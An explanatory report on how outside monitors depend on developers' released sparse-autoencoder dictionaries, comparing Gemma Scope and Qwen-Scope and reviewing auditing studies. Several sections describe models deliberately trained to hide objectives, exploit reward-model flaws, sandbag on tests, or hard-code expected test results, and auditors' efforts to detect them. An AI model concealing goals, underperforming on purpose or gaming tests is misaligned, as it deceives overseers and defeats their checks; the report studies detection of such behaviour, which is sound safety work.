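# Dependence on a single developer's interpretability releases for external AI oversight

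## What is a feature dictionary, and how does an outside monitor use one?

A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions that splits an AI model's internal activity into parts a person can name. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs by examining the computation inside them. The field mostly studies large language models, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token.

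An outside monitor is anyone who checks a model without working for its developer, the organisation that built it. Outside monitors include auditors, academics, public institutes and civil-society groups. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. A monitor can record the internal activity of such an open-weight model as well as its output. That record is a mass of numbers, which the dictionary makes legible. Google itself supplies a large set of dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma models, including the Gemma Scope 2 suite that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. A monitor who uses them relies on Google for both the model and the tool that inspects it.

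### Activations, layers and the trouble with neurons

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of these layers that interpretability researchers still use. In each layer, attention moves information from one token's list to another's, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network) processes each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of overwriting it, so the list at any depth is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream.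 Every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so it is a good place to look for what the model has computed by a given depth.

Individual entries of the residual stream carry no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are more promising because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but a single neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a monitor who saw it fire would learn almost nothing.

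The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles, but when they were rarely active, it stored more. The overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. The researchers said it was very unclear how far this carries over to full-sized models. If it does, the units worth reading are directions, there are more of them than there are numbers in the activation, and only a few are active at any moment.

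### The sparse autoencoder

The commonest kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), builds on that picture. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that rebuilds an activation from a few active features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

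The activation $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds fixed offsets, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets small and negative results to zero. This leaves $M$ numbers, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), then adds the results and another offset to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. $M$ is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than $n$. Google's dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features. In these SAEs, $\sigma$ has a separate threshold for each feature, and it sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

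Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds so as to make the following loss small across billions of recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. Early SAEs penalised the total size of the feature values instead of their number (an L1 penalty). Gemma Scope 2 mostly penalises distance from a target count, so its makers can choose the count in advance. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

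Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) stresses that nobody specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should learn. People later work out what the features mean from the texts that activate them. Ideally, each feature's values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, calls such a feature interpretable.

A toy case shows what the arithmetic leaves out. Take activations of two numbers and a dictionary with only one direction, (1, 0), and set the offsets to zero. For the activation (3, 1) the encoder returns 3, the decoder rebuilds (3, 0), and (0, 1) is left over. The squared length of the activation is 9 + 1 = 10 and that of the leftover is 1, so the dictionary fails to explain 10%. This leftover is the reconstruction error. Now suppose the model happens to use the direction (0, 1) for flattery. The feature readout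 consists of a single 3 and contains no trace of flattery, because a concept without an entry stays in the error, where nothing has a label. (A missing concept whose direction overlapped with (1, 0) would cause a different problem: part of it would turn up as extra activity of the existing feature, under the wrong name.)

A wider dictionary does not necessarily fix this. If we add the direction (0, 1) as a second feature, using it cuts the squared error from 1 to 0 but raises the sparsity penalty from $\lambda$ to $2\lambda$. For this activation, that lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is below 1. When $\lambda$ is above 1, training favours leaving the flattery out. The loss weights a concept by how much length it adds to the activation, which may have little to do with how much a monitor cares about it.

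Developers report reconstruction error in two main ways. The first, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the 10% error from the toy case, but averaged over many tokens and measured relative to the error from always guessing the average activation. The second, delta loss, is how much worse the model's next-token predictions become when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in the running model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for attention or MLP outputs. They conjectured that even small errors in the residual stream matter because all communication between layers passes through it. Because both measures are averages over ordinary text, a dictionary could entirely miss a concept that occurs once in a hundred thousand tokens with hardly any effect on either number. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge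 that SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and they list how much is missed, and how much that matters in practice, among the open problems.

Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but an SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. This helps to trace how one concept leads to another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token equals the earlier feature's activation on that text multiplied by a link strength, which is computed from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text. A related calculation uses only weights to find the tokens that most directly activate a feature. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, these included "owsky", "zyk",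 "chenko" and "kowski". Before anyone had looked at an example sentence, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. The researchers also inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a readable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### From download to finding

Suppose a university group wants to know when an open-weight model flatters its users. It starts by downloading the weights, choosing from those the developer has released. The developer has already decided whether to publish weights, in which sizes and under what licence, and whether to release the base model (the network after pretraining on text), the chat model (the version trained further in conversation, which people usually use), or both.

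The group then needs a dictionary for that model. Whoever trained the dictionary chose the layers, the location within each layer, the width, the L0 and the training text, and for Gemma Scope that was the developer, Google. The group can only choose among the dictionaries released. Google's download page for one Gemma 3 chat model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, offers residual-stream dictionaries in four widths and three bands of L0 (10–20, 30–60 and 60–150), and the group can load any combination with a few lines of code. Google also advises on which to choose. For features tied to behavioural traits, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs from a subset of layers, about 262,000 features wide, with an L0 between 30 and 60. A group without an interpretability specialist has little reason to depart from that advice.

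The outside group does the recording itself. It runs the model on texts it chooses, saves the activations at the layer the dictionary was built for, and passes them through the encoder, which gives a value for every feature at every token. The choice of texts matters because a flattery feature will stay inactive if no prompt invites flattery.

The group then has to find the relevant features among hundreds of thousands. It can search the labels, the short descriptions attached to features, for words like "praise" or "compliment", which is quick on a host such as Neuronpedia, a service that lets people search and run dictionaries online. Or it can run the model on pairs of flattering and plain answers to the same questions and rank features by how much their activation differs between the two. Unlike a label search, the paired comparison can find features that nobody has described yet, but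 the group has to write the pairs.

Somebody must read the feature labels, which a language model usually wrote. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which is to collect examples on which a feature is active and ask a language model for a description that fits them all. Whoever runs this process, typically the dictionary's maker or the host, chooses the labelling model and the examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tested such descriptions by having a language model predict, from the description alone, how active the feature would be on other text, then correlating the predictions with the feature's actual activity. The paper's features scored higher than single neurons on average, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal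 in the last. Scores for individual labels varied widely, and some labels that sound plausible scored poorly. Among the first five features of one early layer, "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a slight negative correlation. A careful group will therefore check the underlying examples before trusting a label.

To use a feature as an alarm, the group must choose a threshold above which it treats an answer as suspect. It needs a sample of answers that people have already judged to make that choice. A threshold that is too low produces too many false alarms, while a high one misses mild cases. If the feature wrongly fires on one harmless answer in a thousand, it produces a thousand false alarms per million harmless answers. Lowering the group's threshold cannot recover the weakest activity, because the SAE's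 own learned threshold has already set it to zero.

The last step is to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes with it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a feature that was active on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" as the next token, as expected for a feature that helps complete "let's". The group can likewise turn down the flattery feature and check whether the praise goes away. What the group learns depends on how it makes the edit. In the toy case, shifting the activation (3, 1) by the change in the feature, from 3 to 0, gives (0, 1), which keeps the unexplained part. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, as Hussein and colleagues describe, gives (0, 0). This removes the unexplained part as well as the feature, so the group can't tell which removal changed the output.

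A successful edit is evidence that the feature influences the output, but it does not rule out other features with the same function. The apostrophe feature did not activate on some apostrophes, and Cunningham and colleagues found two more features that activated in other contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". A monitor who watched only one of the three would have missed some apostrophes.

### Dependence for access and dependence for the dictionary

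The group made nearly all of its decisions after the developer had decided to publish the weights and a dictionary. The group had no part in either of those decisions, and each creates a separate kind of dependence on the developer.

An outsider can usually only send text to a closed model, one that the developer runs on its own machines and does not release, and get text back. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the response to any possible input, but they need the network itself to do this. Anyone without the network would have no activations to put through a published dictionary, so it would be of little use to them. Several of the SAE studies on more modern models used proprietary models, and Lieberum and colleagues remark that this makes it harder for the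 wider community to build on the work.

Once a monitor has downloaded a model's open weights, it no longer depends on the developer for access to the model, though the licence may still restrict how it uses them. But open weights do not by themselves provide a feature dictionary. The developer may release one long after the model, for only some layers, or not at all. The dictionary and the model can also have different licences. For example, Google released the original Gemma Scope dictionaries under a standard permissive licence (CC-BY-4.0) and the Gemma 2 models under a custom one.

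In principle, open weights let a monitor avoid depending on the developer's SAEs, because anyone who can record activations can train an SAE on them. However, Lieberum and colleagues said that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite limited research outside industry. A monitor who cannot afford it can still use a probe, a small classifier trained directly on activations to detect one chosen property. Probes take little compute and need no dictionary, but the monitor must name the property in advance and collect examples of it, so a probe for flattery will detect only flattery. *Position* recommends using SAEs to find problems that nobody had thought to look for, and this is the task for which a monitor without a dictionary has the fewest alternatives.

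## Do dictionaries help outsiders find problems in a model?

An outside monitor's dependence on a developer's dictionary matters only if the dictionary reveals something that simpler methods would miss. Researchers can test this by deliberately training a fault into a model and comparing how often, or how soon, investigators find it with and without a dictionary. They can also choose a known fault and compare how well the dictionary and a probe detect it. Experiments of both kinds have appeared since 2025. The dictionary sometimes gave investigators a useful lead, but simpler methods usually did as well or better when researchers tried them too.

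### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a contest in which four teams looked for an objective that Anthropic had planted in a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The objective involved reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers made up 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the model on synthetic documents that presented these flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggested a general tendency to do whatever the documents had said reward models favour. The researchers also trained it not to admit this tendency.

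The teams knew none of this. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward-model flaws and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Dictionary | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | No | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Prompting only, through an API | No | No | More than 70 |

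One researcher did all of Team 1's work. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features most active on it. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one about reward-model flaws. The passages that activated it most strongly came from the synthetic documents, which revealed the answer.

The work took 1.5 hours with the dictionary and 10 hours without it, but the 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest member of a larger group. Anthropic had originally planned a single team with dictionaries. The organisers split it in two after one member, in New York, found the documents before most of the others, in California, had woken up. The rest of the group took three times as many researcher-hours as the team with no dictionary.

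Training data helped the teams more than the dictionary did. All three successful teams won by finding the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 text sequences in the pretraining data they received. Team 3 found them with plain text searches and never used the weights. It got some of its clues by writing the first words of the model's answers and letting the model continue, which produced mentions of reward models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the contest, calls access to the training data crucial. Team 4 lacked the data, the weights and the dictionary, and its members came from outside Anthropic, so its failure does not show which of these it needed most.

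The researchers later tried an alternative, semantic search, in which a small separate model ranks the training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, a synthetic document ranked 20th. Semantic search doesn't use the model under audit, so it can't extract anything hidden inside it. Marks and colleagues concluded that the feature, too, might have been responding to a surface resemblance between texts about misbehaving AI.

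The dictionary had an advantage when the researchers started from an example of the odd behaviour. A search for documents similar to a chocolate-laced recipe returns more recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model flaws. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. Of the million features in their dictionary, 83 were active on that marker more than 90% of the time, and two of those concerned reward-model flaws. An auditor could read 83 labels quickly, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

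An outside monitor who downloads an open-weight model and its dictionary would be in a different position from all four teams. The monitor usually gets no training data, and without it Team 1 would have had to interpret its feature from other texts. Anthropic's teams also trained their own dictionaries on text that included the synthetic documents, which made a feature for the topic more likely.

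### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) withheld the training data and replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so that they could repeat the search hundreds of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours ranged from flattering the user to quietly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, combining two ways of planting it (training on documents that describe it, or on conversations that display it) with two ways of training the model not to confess, one more effective than the other.

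The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each tool was used in 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per tool.

The dictionary in this experiment came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, not Meta. The researchers ran each target on 50 fixed prompts and took the 50 strongest features at every token. A language model then removed features that were only about syntax and tokens whose features had no common theme. The investigator received the remaining labels.

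With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write up to 100 text fragments, let the target continue them without the usual chat formatting, and showed the investigator the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three tools reads activations, so a monitor with open weights but no dictionary could use all of them.

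Tools that read or alter the target's activations did less well. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, these five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on models trained on conversations. The dictionary helped little on any group of models.

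The investigator could not run the dictionary on prompts it chose, which may have limited its performance. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) worked from the same 50 prompts and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Goodfire built its dictionary for the original Llama, before anyone planted the behaviours, so the dictionary may also have had no features that fitted them well.

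A dictionary helped the investigator find one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, but some other tools helped more. In the version trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 with the dictionary. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to keep asking about AI policy until the model showed the bias. The investigator found it in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

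In another case, the investigator did not follow up on a useful lead from the dictionary. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. One of its active features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with other tools, where the investigator often missed the answer despite having evidence that looks decisive to someone who already knows it. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have learned more from the same labels.

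### Suspicious features and false alarms

A lead is less useful if harmless models produce it too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so their exercise is close to real outside monitoring.

A model sandbags when it scores below its true ability on a test, such as one for dangerous skills. The auditors had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models sandbagged on at least one test. Two did. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that did not sandbag. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

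They did not use SAEs during the game, because training them for each model would have taken significant time and effort. Afterwards, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried Goodfire's dictionary on the two sandbagging models, both derived from Llama 3.3 70B.

Some of the most active features seemed to point to sandbagging because their labels mentioned programming errors, hedging or refusal. Such features tended to appear more in the sandbagging models than in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned step-by-step reasoning. In one sandbagging model, a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on tests than in ordinary chat, and the gap was larger than in the original. But the feature was unusually inactive in that model's ordinary chat, and its test activity stood out from the comparison models only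 after the researchers corrected for that. The feature was also missing from the list of the most active ones, so an auditor would have had to know to look for it. Auditors would also have needed the original model for comparison, which they did not have during the game.

The original Llama's most active feature on the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. Taylor and colleagues note that auditors who saw this in a model under investigation might have mistaken it for evidence of sandbagging.

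This evidence is hard to weigh because the researchers knew the answers beforehand. Someone who knows that a model is sandbagging will probably find a few features with fitting labels among thousands. Apart from the original Llama, the researchers did not run the same search on harmless models to see how often it finds features that fit equally well. Suppose 10 models in 100 sandbag, and a suspicious feature appears in all 10 but also in 45 of the 90 harmless models. An auditor who relies on that feature will flag 55 models, 45 of them wrongly. Taylor and colleagues disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped during the game.

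### Watching for a problem that has a name

A monitor who already knows what to look for can train a probe instead of searching a dictionary. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well probes and SAEs recognise prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They used Google's own model, Gemma 2 9B, and its own dictionaries, Gemma Scope.

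The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They expected the dictionary to do well on this test because a classifier built on a few readable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use the whole activation.

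The probe instead generalized better than the classifiers built on dictionary features. The measure of performance was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

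Reconstruction error accounts for part of the loss. When the researchers trained a probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstructions lacked some information that helps a probe recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and selecting different features from the dictionary could not recover it.

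The dictionary did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison, so the probe benefited too.

The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said the probing result alone would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the few clear successes mostly came from niche or contrived tasks. SAEs also had known defects, such as features that don't match any precise description. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find cases where they beat simple alternatives. The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring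 puzzling behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also used Gemma Scope and reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative. Their paper shares two authors with the Google DeepMind work, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

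Marks, first author of the paper on Anthropic's contest, objected that this kind of probing was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let a person who understands the features choose which ones the classifier may use. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse result than the probe's would have been acceptable, but that a wide gap suggested either that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent was not a true concept in the model.

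Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative results on classification may be compatible, because the experiments used different features, different ways of combining information across tokens and different baselines. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, for instance, SAE features seemed to have an advantage when they used every token of a text, but the advantage shrank when the competing probe also used every token.

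### Known problems, unknown problems and those in between

A monitor with open weights and a few thousand labelled examples can train a good probe for a problem like harmful intent, so it loses little by doing without the developer's dictionary. The main reason to use the dictionary is to find problems that nobody has named. A feature can suggest a question to ask the model, as one did with AI regulation, and the monitor can then check the suspicion by ordinary prompting. A misleading label wastes some time if the monitor checks this way, but does more damage if the monitor treats the feature as an alarm and acts on it without a further check.

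It is still unclear whether dictionaries are the best source of such leads. Someone replying to Marks pointed out that some rival techniques work with limited access to a model or need no large upfront investment. AuditBench's results support this, since its three best tools needed only prompting.

Marks sees more promise in problems that a monitor can name but cannot isolate in data. A model might give the answer its own computation supports, or the answer it predicts a person will think correct, and in most examples the two coincide. A probe trained on those examples could be detecting either. He attributed most of interpretability's expected value to cases like this one, and only about 35% to problems that nobody anticipated. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting the right data as into interpretability.

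None of these experiments tested an outside group in the position of one using Gemma Scope. Such a group has the weights and the developer's dictionary, but it has no training data and does not know what is wrong with the model. Anthropic's teams also had the training data, Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues used a third party's dictionary, and Google DeepMind chose its problem in advance. Any estimate of what a developer's release adds to an open-ended search therefore has to be inferred from similar cases. In the sandbagging game, auditors with 160 person-hours left SAEs out because they would have had to train them first, which is one practical reason a ready-made dictionary could matter.

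## Which models and layers do developers' releases cover?

A ready-made SAE saves a monitor work only if it fits the model being examined. Each SAE reads activations from one place in one layer of one model, so covering a model family takes hundreds of SAEs, and the developer decides which to train. Google and Alibaba have published large suites for their own open-weight models. Google released Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in April 2026, and its Qwen team describes the suite in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

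### The three releases compared

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B |
| Version | Base for all three; chat for 9B only | Base and chat for all five | Chat for Qwen3.5-27B; base for the other six |
| Layers | All for 2B and 9B base; three each for 27B base and 9B chat | All, with more settings at four depths | All |
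| Sites within a layer | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output; residual stream only for 27B and 9B chat; transcoders for 2B | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output; transcoders; some tools that span layers | Residual stream only |
| Widths | 16K and 65K throughout 2B; 16K and 131K throughout 9B base; 131K for 27B; 16K and 131K for 9B chat; up to 1M at selected layers of 2B and 9B base | 16K and 262K at every layer; also 65K and, in the residual stream, 1M at four depths | 32K to 80K; also 128K for 30B-A3B and 35B-A3B |
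| Training data | 4 to 16 billion tokens of text like Gemma 1's pretraining text | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining text, then conversations for the chat versions | 0.5 billion tokens of Qwen pretraining data |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Custom "qwen" licence, with a restriction on use |

Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0 separately. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of the two smaller base models, but only three of the 46 layers (10, 22 and 34) of the largest, the 27B model. They also covered three of the 9B chat model's 42 layers (9, 20 and 31), and trained no dictionaries for the other two chat models.

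Gemma Scope 2 filled most of these gaps. It covers every layer of ten models, the base and chat versions of five sizes, but the choice of settings varies by layer. At most layers, a monitor can choose between two widths and two L0 targets, 10 and 100. More widths and targets are available at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model). The dictionaries that Google recommends for behavioural traits exist only at these four depths. A monitor who thinks flattery is easiest to detect at layer 25 would have to use a dictionary that is sparser or denser than the recommended one.

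The suite also includes two kinds of tool that span layers. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for the activations of several layers (here the same four), which helps when a model spreads one concept across layers. A cross-layer transcoder uses features read at one layer to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. When McDougall and colleagues traced how the 1B chat model arrived at a prediction, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than ordinary ones to account for the same share of the influence on that prediction, which makes the resulting diagram easier to read. However, Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, so anyone monitoring a larger Gemma 3 model has to trace with ordinary transcoders.

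Alibaba also covered every layer of the models it chose, but with less variety in the dictionaries. Its seven models have 272 layers in total, and each layer has two dictionaries, both for the residual stream. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs and uses only a few of them for any one token. The 30B-A3B model has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. For the other five models, a layer's two dictionaries have the same width and differ in L0, which is 50 or 100. For the mixtures of experts, the narrow dictionary always has an L0 of 50 and the wide one 100, so if the two disagree, a monitor can't tell whether the width or the L0 is responsible.

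Neither company's suite covers its closed flagship models. Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max run on the companies' own machines, so outsiders could not use a dictionary for them even if one were released. Alibaba's suite also leaves out some open-weight models, including the largest in the Qwen3 family, with 235 billion parameters. A monitor can study smaller related models, but finding a feature in Gemma 3 27B is not evidence that Gemini has the same feature.

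### Three meanings of a chat dictionary

Every suite has at least one dictionary for a chat model, but the developers trained these dictionaries on different kinds of text. For the Gemma 2 9B chat model, Lieberum and colleagues used ordinary pretraining documents and added the formatting that marks a user's message and the start of a reply. The model therefore processed documents formatted as conversations and did not generate replies.

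For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took real user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma chat models answer them. They then trained the base dictionaries further on the activations from these conversations.

Alibaba's one chat dictionary, for Qwen3.5-27B, belongs to a suite that the Qwen team trained on samples of its in-house pretraining data. The activations come from the chat model, but *Qwen-Scope* mentions no conversations in the training text. A dictionary is more likely to have a feature for something that was common in its training text, and flattery of a user should be more common in conversations than in web pages or books. Gemma Scope 2 therefore has the advantage for finding flattery.

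The amount of training text also differs. Alibaba Cloud reports using 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of what Google used for even the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about 50 times in Alibaba's sample and 400 times in Google's. Training on the smaller sample is less likely to produce a feature for a rare concept, although neither sample guarantees one.

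### The terms of use

Google licenses its dictionaries under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use and adapt them, including for profit, as long as they credit Google. Alibaba's terms are narrower. The download page for one Qwen 30B-A3B dictionary names a custom licence and adds a caution that forbids using such tools to produce harmful content or to interfere with a model's capabilities "for non-scientific research purposes". Anyone who breaks these rules loses permission automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on how to interpret them. Qwen attaches the same caution to a dictionary for the 27B chat model.

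An audit could easily conflict with this wording. A monitor often turns a feature down to see whether a behaviour disappears, which literally interferes with the model's capabilities. Safety tests also produce harmful text on purpose. A university group could reasonably call this scientific research, but it is less certain that a firm that sells audits could. If the caution's meaning were in doubt, the developer of the audited model would decide it.

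### What a gap costs the monitor

The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have written, which limits the damage from a missing layer. If Gemma 2 27B forms a concept at layer 15, a monitor may still see it at layer 22. However, the monitor could not tell which intermediate layer it came from, and would miss it if another layer had cancelled it out by then. Gemma Scope does not show what the model adds in its last 11 layers.

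Missing sites limit what the monitor can explain. A residual-stream dictionary can show that a concept is present, but not which part of the model put it there. Suppose a flattery feature activates as the model starts answering someone who has shared a poem. Attention may have carried over the user's remark that the poem took months to write, or an MLP may have produced the feature from what was already at that token. Dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs help distinguish these possibilities, and transcoders can trace the MLP's contribution further back. With Qwen-Scope alone, the monitor would need a cruder test, such as switching off a whole attention block and checking whether the feature goes away.

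A dictionary can cover the right model and layer but still work less well on kinds of text that were rare in its training data. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several kinds of text, and it did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They conjectured that this was because the training text was mostly English. A monitor who checks conversations in Polish or Greek may therefore get poorer results. Neither company's suite includes the pretraining text behind it, so outsiders can't check in advance how often a language or topic appeared there.

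### Monitoring the chat version of Qwen3-8B

Suppose the university group that wants to detect flattery chooses Qwen3-8B. Alibaba publishes two versions of this model, and the one with "Base" in its name has only been through pretraining. The group wants the chat version because people talk to that one.

Qwen-Scope has dictionaries for the base version only. It has two for the residual stream at each of the 36 layers, and each dictionary has about 65,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. The group can record the chat model's activations and pass them through the base model's dictionaries. Qwen considers this reasonable in most situations, and its sample command for the 30B-A3B model also pairs the base model's dictionary with the chat model.

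The group can therefore run the paired comparison of flattering and plain answers at any depth. It can also start from a single bad answer, as the Qwen team did when a Qwen3 model included Chinese text in its reply to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how strongly they responded to that reply and found one for the Chinese language. When the team suppressed that feature, the model answered in English. A feature for flattery will probably be harder to find, because a tone is harder to recognise in a feature's examples than a language is.

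The suite lacks several things that the group would want:

- There is no dictionary trained on the chat version, so anything that chat training added to the model may have no feature of its own.
- There are no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs and no transcoders, so the group can see a flattery feature but can't readily trace its source.
- The only width is about 65,000, while Gemma Scope 2 goes up to a million.
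- The download pages for the sister models list files of weights, one per layer, without labels. If the 8B files are the same, the group will have to write labels for the features itself or find someone who has. The 72 dictionaries have about 4.7 million features in total.

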